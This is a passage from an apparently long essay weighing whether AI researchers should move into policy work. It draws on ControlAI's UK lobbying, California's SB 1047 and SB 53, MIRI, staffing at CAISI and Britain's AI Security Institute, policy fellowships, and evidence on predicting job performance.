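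In September, Sobel went further and introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Individual members' bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law, so this refusal probably matters more than the letter.

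ControlAI has been most successful with politicians who don't make government policy. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and only about one between a minister and ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers, whose meetings don't appear in public records. It also briefed the prime minister's office. But British governments largely control what Parliament has time to pass, so persuading a hundred members may not bring a law any closer.

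Without ControlAI, most of this would probably not have happened so early. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI also supplied the bill's text, which few MPs' offices have the staff to write. Some MPs would probably have taken up the subject anyway in 2026, when AI agents began to cause security incidents. ControlAI's main effect may have been to give those MPs a bill to support and colleagues who agree with them.

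ControlAI's campaign no longer depends entirely on strangers answering emails. By July 2026, the former MP Luciana Berger, now a peer, was leading it, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Newcomers can evidently start campaigning without connections, though ControlAI acquired them as soon as it could.

The method seems to work in other countries too, at least for getting meetings. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). It had only one employee in Canada, but the work there led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Several well-known AI researchers and campaigners testified, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. ControlAI spent months emailing and following up, so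 the researchers only had to prepare and give evidence.

### What researchers' names are worth

García Martínez openly relies on researchers' authority. A policy adviser who claims without such backing that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, so in briefings García Martínez shows politicians a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies. Politicians start to take the claim seriously when they see who signed.

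Wasil helped draft that sentence before he left for Washington, though he doubted that another open letter would achieve much. He now thinks his contribution did over 100 times as much good as many other things he has done. This is his own estimate, and he shares the credit with everyone who signed or promoted the statement, but García Martínez's briefings show that the statement was still useful two years later.

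Signing a statement takes a few minutes, so an influential researcher can help a campaign without giving up any research. Few researchers are that influential, however, and each signature adds less than the last. The first Nobel laureate on a list may change a politician's mind, but the two-hundredth professor won't. The signature of the researcher with the CAISI offer would probably add little too. She would add more by answering a question that the famous signatories can't, such as whether a particular test would have caught a particular failure.

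The International AI Safety Report gives scientists a more formal way to use their authority. The British government commissioned it after hosting the first global summit on AI safety in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. In Pielke's terms, its contributors are science arbiters with official standing.

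British politicians have used the report. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited it in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. García Martínez quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". ControlAI's staff now show other politicians the report and Kyle's remarks about it. The second edition came out on February 3, 2026, and Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, brought it up in the House of Lords that day, according to Parallel Parliament.

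These examples show that politicians find the report useful to quote, but not that it has changed what any government does. Britain paid for the report, so its ministers were always likely to mention it. Kyle might have given the same warning based on advice from his own AI Security Institute. The report's more important effect may be to make some arguments harder to defend. An official who dismisses loss of control as a fantasy now has to explain why experts nominated by 30 governments took it seriously.

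Each contributor's share of this is probably small, because if one of the hundred experts had declined, the organisers could usually have found someone else to write the same few pages. Bengio would have been much harder to replace, because he is trusted by governments that disagree on many issues and is willing to spend his time summarising other people's work.

### Two California bills

Researchers can also use their authority to oppose each other, as they did over SB 1047. This California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. It would also have let the state sue them if their models caused a disaster.

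In August 2024, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed a letter with Hinton and Bengio calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database helped start the boom in machine learning, argued that the bill would harm academic research and openly released models. Other academics signed a letter opposing it, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, campaigned against it.

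A legislator with no technical background could find a world-famous scientist to support either vote. Both houses passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how risky a model's use was. Critics had made the same points, but technology companies and members of Congress from his own party had also lobbied him, so nobody can say how much the scientists' opposition mattered.

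Each group of researchers may have made a large difference, even if the two cancelled each other out. If Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet, opponents could have told the governor that leading scientists rejected the bill, and without Li and LeCun's opposition, supporters could have claimed that the experts were on their side. So a researcher who expects prominent opponents still has a reason to speak, although she shouldn't expect the policy to move far.

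After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on regulating advanced AI: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it, citing the report, and Newsom signed it in September.

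| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 requires | Was it in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| More openness about safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Yes, in a stricter form |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Companies may not punish staff working on safety for reporting serious dangers | Yes |
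| Assessment by outside experts | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators but need not hire any | Yes, as a compulsory yearly audit |
| Thresholds that don't rely on one measure | The strictest duties depend on both computing power and revenue | Partly, with computing power and training cost |

Most of the group's recommendations became law in some form, but nearly all of the ideas had been in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The whistleblower protections were in SB 53 before the group published even its draft. Wiener also proposed compulsory outside audits in July, but these were dropped before the final vote. The working group probably contributed few new ideas. It gave the governor a reason to sign a bill that resembled parts of the one he had vetoed, and gave legislators a list of measures endorsed by one of SB 1047's best-known critics.

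That was still a considerable contribution. Without the group, Wiener might have put forward another bill that Newsom would have vetoed, or waited for a new governor. But the group depended on people with other skills. Wiener and his staff kept working on the issue after the veto, and negotiated the changes that made the bill acceptable. Three advocacy organizations, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote, which made it harder for opponents to claim that no developer could accept it.

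SB 53 is the clearest case of researchers' advice entering a binding AI law, and the group's leaders gave that advice without leaving their jobs. The governor had asked for their advice, though, and a legislator was waiting to use it. The same recommendations from academics nobody had asked would probably have had much less effect. The law also made less difference than a list of its provisions suggests, because several leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It mainly made such promises harder to abandon and extended them to companies that had made none.

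### A research institute that turned to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved most of its effort from research to policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of making very capable AI systems safe. In 2020 its leaders admitted that their main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now come first.

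Bourgon and his colleagues had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built superintelligent AI. They thought the best remaining hope was for governments to agree to stop its development. They had also found politicians and the public much more willing to listen after ChatGPT came out than they had expected. Wasil had come to the same conclusion about Congress.

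MIRI has reached more people since then. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, which became a New York Times bestseller. A new team of MIRI researchers works on technical governance and has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, including ways to monitor chips. According to Andrea, Bourgon testified at the Canadian hearings that ControlAI's work brought about.

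No government has yet agreed to the halt MIRI wants, but some politicians now openly support a ban. In September 2026, Out-Law noted that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce one in the US Senate, though it thought the bill was unlikely to get far. This change is partly due to MIRI, but also to ControlAI, Hinton, Bengio and the fact that AI systems have become much more capable since MIRI changed course. The book might have sold far fewer copies if it had come out in 2015.

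MIRI's leaders thought they gave up little by making the move, because they no longer expected their research to solve the problem. In the terms of the earlier example, they were giving up perhaps one unit of research by their own estimate, not ten. Researchers who think alignment is more tractable would estimate a larger loss, though even they may doubt that a programme its own leaders considered a failure would have produced much. The researcher with the CAISI offer is in a different position if her safety tests work and other people use them. MIRI's example gives her a reason to ask whether her research is still likely to succeed, but not to leave it if she concludes that it is.

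## What happens when AI researchers join government

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose an AI researcher, Collin Burns, to run CAISI, the agency that has offered the machine-learning researcher a job. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had published research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a science administrator with long government experience. Fall left after about three months.

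### Two directors in four months

Reports disagree about what happened to Burns. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also wrote that Burns lasted four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer.

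The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but later corrected this.

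The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and why he lost it. But the Daily Signal's sources gave no reason, so their version doesn't rule out Anthropic as the cause. Neither account mentions a complaint about his ability.

Fall had the government experience that Burns lacked. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He had also served in the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department didn't explain his departure, though an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter says both that Fall resigned and, citing press reports, that the White House ousted him.

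Neither man kept the job, despite Burns's expertise and Fall's government experience. Their cases show that a director's tenure can depend on things that have little to do with skill. But two cases at one agency can't show that either background is useless, since both men might have lasted for years under another administration.

CAISI still had no permanent head in November. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

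The researcher would be an evaluator, though, and evaluators seem to have faced less disruption than directors. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with the agency said it was continuing its testing and research as usual. It is less clear whether anyone with power used the results.

### When the tests don't decide

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company took them offline. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what that model could do. But Transformer found little sign that the evaluations influenced the decision to impose the controls.

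Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes who did have influence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Amazon took its concerns about the company's safety to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit while Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington.

CAISI's tests may have mattered more about two weeks later, when the department lifted the controls. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and officials may have lifted the controls for other reasons. Still, technical evidence is useful to politicians who want to reverse a decision without admitting it was wrong.

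CAISI has also found it harder to publish. After reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI continued publishing for a time. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and Khanna cites a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. By November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It also removed from its website the details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Quartz, 2026).

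Unpublished test results can still inform the officials who see them, but other researchers can't check them or build on them, and a developer with poor results faces less public pressure to fix the problem. A researcher used to publishing might therefore find that the same work has much less effect at CAISI than it would have had in her laboratory.

CAISI is also short of money. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. IFP estimated that even a limited version of the agency would need $26 million a year, and a properly equipped one $84 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the $10 million from Congress would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. In such a small team, one more good evaluator could make a large difference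 if she had the computing power to run her tests.

### Paul Christiano and the first American institute

Christiano's appointment went better. He had helped develop the method that companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences, and had founded a non-profit whose evaluation team became METR. In April 2024 the Biden administration made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), to design and run tests of advanced models.

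VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, were threatening to resign over his appointment because they thought his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. The administration appointed him despite this opposition and his public statements that there was a substantial chance of AI causing a catastrophe.

Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had worked on economic policy in the White House, directed the institute, so Christiano didn't have to run it or negotiate with companies on his own. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By the end of 2024, it had tested one model from each company jointly with its British counterpart and published the results. Both companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily,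 and neither test is known to have delayed a release. Still, the institute was testing unreleased models about a year after it was founded, which would have been difficult without people like Christiano to design the tests and Kelly to obtain the models.

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff that month were still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies and makes people easier to dismiss. A former Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that the new administration would do best to keep and expand its non-partisan technical staff, even if it wanted a different policy.

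Few figures on turnover at the institute itself are public, but NIST lost more than 700 positions in about a year, according to CyberScoop. Its information technology laboratory lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and has 289 left. Some of them took voluntary departure schemes rather than being dismissed.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain recruited several people like Burns and kept its institute stable. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and became chief technology officer. She is a less clear example of an outside expert, because her doctorate was on AI governance and she had helped build a research centre on the subject before joining OpenAI.

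In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for scarce skills. Its technical staff, who numbered about 90 that August, could earn far more at a leading AI company.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective. It has tested models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities for developers to fix, and non-profits in other countries use its evaluation software. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of the department that runs the institute, and it doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers would have found anyway.

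Unlike CAISI, the AI Security Institute still publishes a lot. It has published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and it found that two recent open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use that estimate to judge how long they have before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, and producing it took people who could competently test both kinds of model.

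Funding and political support may help explain why the two institutes fared so differently. CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. The British institute also kept the support of both main parties. A Conservative government set it up, and a Labour one kept funding it after changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025. The Trump administration renamed its institute too, but didn't give it the same backing.

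British researchers have also worked alongside people who know politics. Henry de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. De Zoete had been a political adviser to a cabinet minister and later advised a prime minister on AI. In September the government appointed Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By then Leung had spent about three years in government, while CAISI's two 2026 directors would have needed about two to see a single budget through and staff a team.

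The institute's position is less secure than its record suggests, because it has no legal power to make companies hand over models and depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access to unreleased models has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate situation while calls for regulation grow.

### Fellowships

Experts can also enter government through fellowships. An outside organisation selects and trains them, and usually pays them while they work in a public office for a year or two. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, has placed dozens of people with expertise in AI, biosecurity and similar subjects in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

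Because the office doesn't pay a fellow, she seldom takes a post that a staff member would have filled. Instead, she displaces the next applicant for the fellowship. If that applicant is nearly as good, the fellow adds little by winning the place, even if the programme as a whole adds a great deal.

Chris Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, is an example of what a fellow can achieve by staying on. He joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and then became a permanent adviser. In 2018 the office revealed that the company Securus was letting police locate almost any American's phone, using data from the phone companies. The largest carriers soon promised to stop selling such data to middlemen. Soghoian had spent years finding this kind of flaw, but he also worked for a senator who had campaigned on surveillance long before Soghoian arrived. In an office with no interest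 in privacy, his knowledge might have had little effect.

One success is weak evidence about the average fellow, and neither programme has published an evaluation that compares its fellows with similar people who didn't get a place. Horizon says most of its former fellows have continued in policy work. But people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some would have done so without one.

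The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar programme since 1973, when it placed seven scientists and engineers in Congress. More than 4,000 people have been through it, including Rush Holt, a physicist who later served 16 years as a congressman. AAAS has told applicants that about 40% to 50% of each class stay in policy and 20% to 25% return to the kind of work they did before, while most of the rest try something new.

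AAAS's evaluations rely mainly on surveys of fellows and the people who worked with them. Fellows often say the year taught them how policy is made and changed their careers, and many offices ask for another fellow when the first one leaves. This is good evidence that offices find scientists useful, especially when they don't have to pay them. It doesn't show that the fellows improved laws or regulations, which is still an open question after half a century of the program.

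A programme could learn more about its effect by choosing fellows by lottery. Suppose it draws 30 fellows at random from 60 good finalists. If 70% of the fellows and 45% of the other finalists were working in policy five years later, the gap of 25 points would be about twice its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The programme would then know how many extra people it had brought into policy work, but measuring whether they had improved any policies would be much harder.

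### Conflicts of interest and funders

A researcher from an AI company may own shares in it, have friends there or hope to go back. American law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, so she may have to sell her shares. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials for a year from working on specific matters that involve a former employer, unless the agency gives permission.

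These rules reduce the risk of bias, but they also limit what recruits can work on. According to Quartz, CAISI works with five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. A recruit who has to stay away from one of them may lose the chance to work on the company she understands best. If she stays only as long as Fall did, the restriction will still apply when she leaves. A large team can give that company's models to someone else, but a small one may have nobody suitable.

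Barring recruits who have worked at AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how these models work. The British institute's strongest reason to go easy on developers is that they can withdraw access, and this would also put pressure on evaluators who had never worked in industry. A law requiring developers to hand over models for testing would probably make evaluators more independent than a stricter rule about former employers would.

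Fellowships raise questions about who funds them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows, funded largely by Coefficient Giving, were working on AI in several federal departments and congressional offices. Coefficient Giving's money came mainly from a Facebook co-founder, and its leaders had personal and financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and towards speculative catastrophes, and that licensing rules it favoured might protect the leading companies from competition.

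Politico showed where Horizon's fellows worked and who paid for them, but not that they had changed any bill. Horizon replied that it doesn't tell fellows what to think or work on, and that the offices choose whom to take. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a funder that selects people who already share its worries doesn't need to instruct them. If only one person in a senator's office understands AI, the whole office may come to see the subject as that person does.

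Politico reported in December 2023 that AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, were also helping to pay for a group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Offices that turned down all privately funded fellows would therefore lose help from both sides and rely more on lobbyists. Congress would do better to pay for its own technical staff. Until it does, offices can at least name the funder whenever a fellow works on a bill, and take fellows from programmes with different funders.

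### Unelected experts and party politics

Some people object that unelected experts shouldn't set the agenda. The export controls of June 2026 are a poor example, because politicians made the decision and the experts seem to have had little say. The objection is stronger for choices politicians rarely notice, such as which dangers to test for. If an agency tests whether models can help make weapons but not whether they treat job applicants unfairly, the public will hear much more about weapons.

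Politicians sometimes set the list of tests themselves. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them. Publication matters for legitimacy as well as for science, because voters can't object to a test they don't know about. Budd and Khanna, who belong to different parties, both wanted CAISI's work made public.

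Recruiting well-known experts may also tie an issue to one party. Lawfare found the American institute's loss of capacity under Trump less surprising than the losses elsewhere in NIST, because Biden's administration had created the institute to reduce the risks of AI. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". A new government that wants to show that things have changed can easily remove someone closely associated with the old policy.

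Staying out of party politics offers only limited protection. The administration reportedly objected to Burns because he had worked for a company it disliked. He could hardly have foreseen that when he joined the company, and the researcher can't predict which employer will be out of favour in three years. But a civil servant who runs tests attracts less attention than a director, and an agency that recruits from universities and several companies is harder to portray as working for one of them.

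### What a technical recruit needs

A researcher's tests are most likely to change a decision if her agency has a mandate to make or inform it. On some questions, CAISI's mandate is weaker than its name suggests. For example, Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier" models. A specialist in hacking tests who wants to influence that decision might do better at the National Security Agency, while a specialist in biological risks would lose nothing by choosing CAISI.

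She also needs a senior official who will take her findings into meetings she can't attend and defend her when those findings are unwelcome. But she can lose that protection. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, but no longer holds the post. Several of the White House's technical advisers had left or were leaving by June. An agency that relied on one of these people to get its results to the president would have had to start again with someone else.

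Colleagues who know the process can make up for much of a researcher's inexperience, as Kelly did for Christiano. She would need someone to tell her when a decision is still open, which office has to approve a document, and how to write a finding so that a busy appointee will use it. If CAISI loses such colleagues, learning this will take up her first months there instead of a week.

The value of staying in a post long enough is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, researcher A would produce 6 units a year in a policy post that would otherwise stay empty, and research would lose one unit a year without her. Suppose she achieves nothing in her first nine months because she is learning how the agency works.

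| Time in post | Policy work | Loss to research | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 years | 7.5 | 2 | +5.5 |
| 4 years | 19.5 | 4 | +15.5 |

Someone who expects to leave within a year should therefore hesitate even if the post would otherwise stay empty. Joining looks worse if policy specialist B would have taken the job, produced 5 units a year from the first day, and now leaves the field. A's nine months of learning then result in a total loss of 4.5 units. She never makes up that loss, because the one unit of policy work she later adds each year beyond what B would have done only offsets the unit lost to research. An evaluator who can run useful tests in her first month would lose far less, so the case against joining is strongest for general advisory posts, where knowing the agency is much of the job.

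## How to test fit and weigh it against what the field needs

The researcher with the CAISI offer can ask about her successor and the runner-up, but she also needs to estimate how good she would be at policy work, which she has never done. A small error in that estimate can greatly change how much she should expect to add. If she expects to produce 6 units a year and the runner-up would produce 5, she expects to add 1 unit. If she turns out to be 10% worse, she produces 5.4 units and adds only 0.4, which is 60% less than she expected.

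80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats a person's impact in a job as the job's average impact multiplied by their fit, where a fit of 1 means performing like the typical person in that job. Suppose the typical recruit has an impact of 1 in research and 2 in policy. A researcher with a fit of 1.5 in research and 0.6 in policy would have an impact of 1.5 in research and 1.2 in policy. She would do more good by staying in research, even though policy needs people more.

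### How much people differ

Gaps in fit that large are more common in some kinds of work than in others. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) estimated how much output varies among people doing the same job. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. If output in complex jobs follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people produce between half and one and a half times the average. Someone who moved from the top of that range in one job to the bottom in another would need the new job to be three times as important to make up for the drop.

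Research may be more unequal. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of 54 fields. In every field, a heavy-tailed curve called a power law fitted the counts better than a bell curve. But they counted only people who had published in those journals at least once, leaving out everyone who tried and failed. *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, a published reply, lists several measurement choices that can make performance look far more unequal than it is, including leaving out part of the range. It reports that a bell curve fitted best with better measures.

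80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that the top 10% of people produce about a quarter of the output in many ordinary jobs, but from a third to nearly all of it in fields such as science and publishing. Some of this difference comes from luck or popularity. A reader commenting on *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that researchers tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. For someone choosing a career, only the predictable part of the difference matters. 80,000 Hours found the clearest evidence of predictable differences in science, where school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications.

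None of this research measured policy staff. Many people write a rule together, which limits how much one of them can add, so most policy jobs probably resemble other complex jobs more than research. But some policy work consists of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a researcher has to spot a flaw in a rule, get a meeting, persuade an official, draft a correction and defend it in review. With a 90% chance at each step, she succeeds 59% of the time. If her chance of getting the meeting is only 30%, she succeeds 20% of the time, and doing every other step perfectly would raise that only to 30%. Working with a colleague who has a 90% chance of getting the meeting would raise it to 59%.

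She also knows much less about her fit for policy than for research. She has years of papers to judge her research by, but for policy she should start by assuming she would be about average and adjust as evidence comes in. Even her research record may be partly due to her laboratory. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after moving to another firm.

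### How well anyone can predict performance

Employers have tried to predict performance for a century, with modest success. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier reviews of employers' selection methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 would mean that it is useless. The last column converts each average correlation into the chance that the better scorer of two candidates is also the better worker, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

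| Method | Average correlation | Correlation in the worst tenth of settings | Better scorer is better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.42 | below 0.18 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | below 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | below 0.21 | 61% |
| Questionnaire about interests | 0.24 | below −0.08 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | below −0.01 | 56% |
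| Years of experience | 0.07 | below −0.07 | 52% |

Researchers dispute these figures. An employer can measure the performance only of people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, the test will look less useful than it was for sorting all the applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews adjusted too much. About 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom employers had mostly chosen without using the test, so those studies needed little adjustment. Adjusting less cut the figure for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. The figure for work samples is now 0.33, down from 0.54.

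Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They object that it adjusts the figures for some methods but not others, and compares methods such as interviews with traits such as intelligence. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their principle of not adjusting a figure when the data needed to adjust it are missing.

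The dispute matters little to someone choosing a career. Even if the old figure for work samples was right, the higher scorer of two people would be the better worker 68% of the time instead of 61%. A newer review by Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, covering more than 30,000 people, found that interviews explain about 9% of the variation in performance, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024). That is a correlation of 0.3, which falls between the table's two figures for interviews.

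None of these methods measures how well people predict their own performance in a job they have never done. The questionnaires come closest, because they ask people what they enjoy, and in some settings high scorers performed slightly worse. 80,000 Hours compares trusting one's gut to an unstructured interview, but people know more about themselves than an interviewer learns in an hour. Its better reason for doubt is that intuition improves through practice with quick feedback, as in chess, whereas people make only a few major career decisions and wait years to see the results.

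### Tests in order of cost

Since every method is weak, the researcher should use several, starting with the ones that take the least effort. She should write down beforehand what result would change her mind, because after a year in an office she will have friends there and reasons to think it went well.

She could start by writing a two-page policy memo on a current question, such as how a draft rule should define an adequate safety test. This takes about ten hours. She should send it to about five people who have handled such memos at work, since 80,000 Hours advises averaging at least five opinions. She learns more by asking whether they would pass it to their boss than by asking whether they liked it. If three of the five would, that counts in favour of moving into policy.

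A poor first memo means little, because memo-writing is partly learned on the job, and Sackett and colleagues note that work samples don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. The third memo is a fairer test. If readers still have the same complaint, for example that they can't tell what she wants the official to do, that counts against her.

Answering a public consultation takes a few days and tests whether someone without policy expertise can find a problem that officials have the power to fix. If an official calls her with a question, or the final text changes at the point she raised, that is strong evidence that she is a good fit. She can infer little from hearing nothing. If she reads the whole draft and finds that none of her knowledge applies to it, she should doubt whether the office that wrote it needs her.

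She can spend a day with an agency's staff to see what the work is like from hour to hour, which 80,000 Hours considers the best predictor of job satisfaction. She should ask for an ordinary day, including the meetings and the waiting for other people's approval. It is a good sign if she saw a decision that her knowledge would have improved and wants to come back. If she is relieved to return to her laboratory, that is a bad sign, even if she found the people interesting.

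She can also apply for jobs before she is sure she wants one. Employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work, so their decisions can help her judge her fit, and she can decline an offer. But applying can take a lot of time. One senior professional trying to enter AI safety described a hiring process with eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

A fellowship of about three months lets her do the work under supervision. The best result is that the host asks her to stay or another office tries to hire her. If the host is still giving her tasks that nobody needs after six weeks, she should ask why, since the office may be at fault. The trial should count for more than her résumé. One employer in the field reported that candidates with impressive records had done surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background had excelled.

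A year's leave of absence is the largest commitment, so it should come last. By the end, her tests should be in regular use or have informed a decision, and her manager should prefer her to any other likely candidate. She should also be willing to do the job for several more years at that salary. If she meets only one of these conditions, she should probably return to her old job.

80,000 Hours suggests ending the investigation when new tests stop changing one's best guess. So if five readers, an agency's staff and two employers have all told the researcher the same thing, she can act on it and may never need the leave of absence.

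### A developer who retrained for AI policy

In 2026 a Canadian software developer published a post-mortem of their attempt to move into AI policy. The developer had studied philosophy, written software for about five years, and come to think that machine-learning researchers and policymakers were talking past each other. In 2023 the developer enrolled in a Canadian master's programme after noticing on LinkedIn that many people in interesting policy jobs had taken it.

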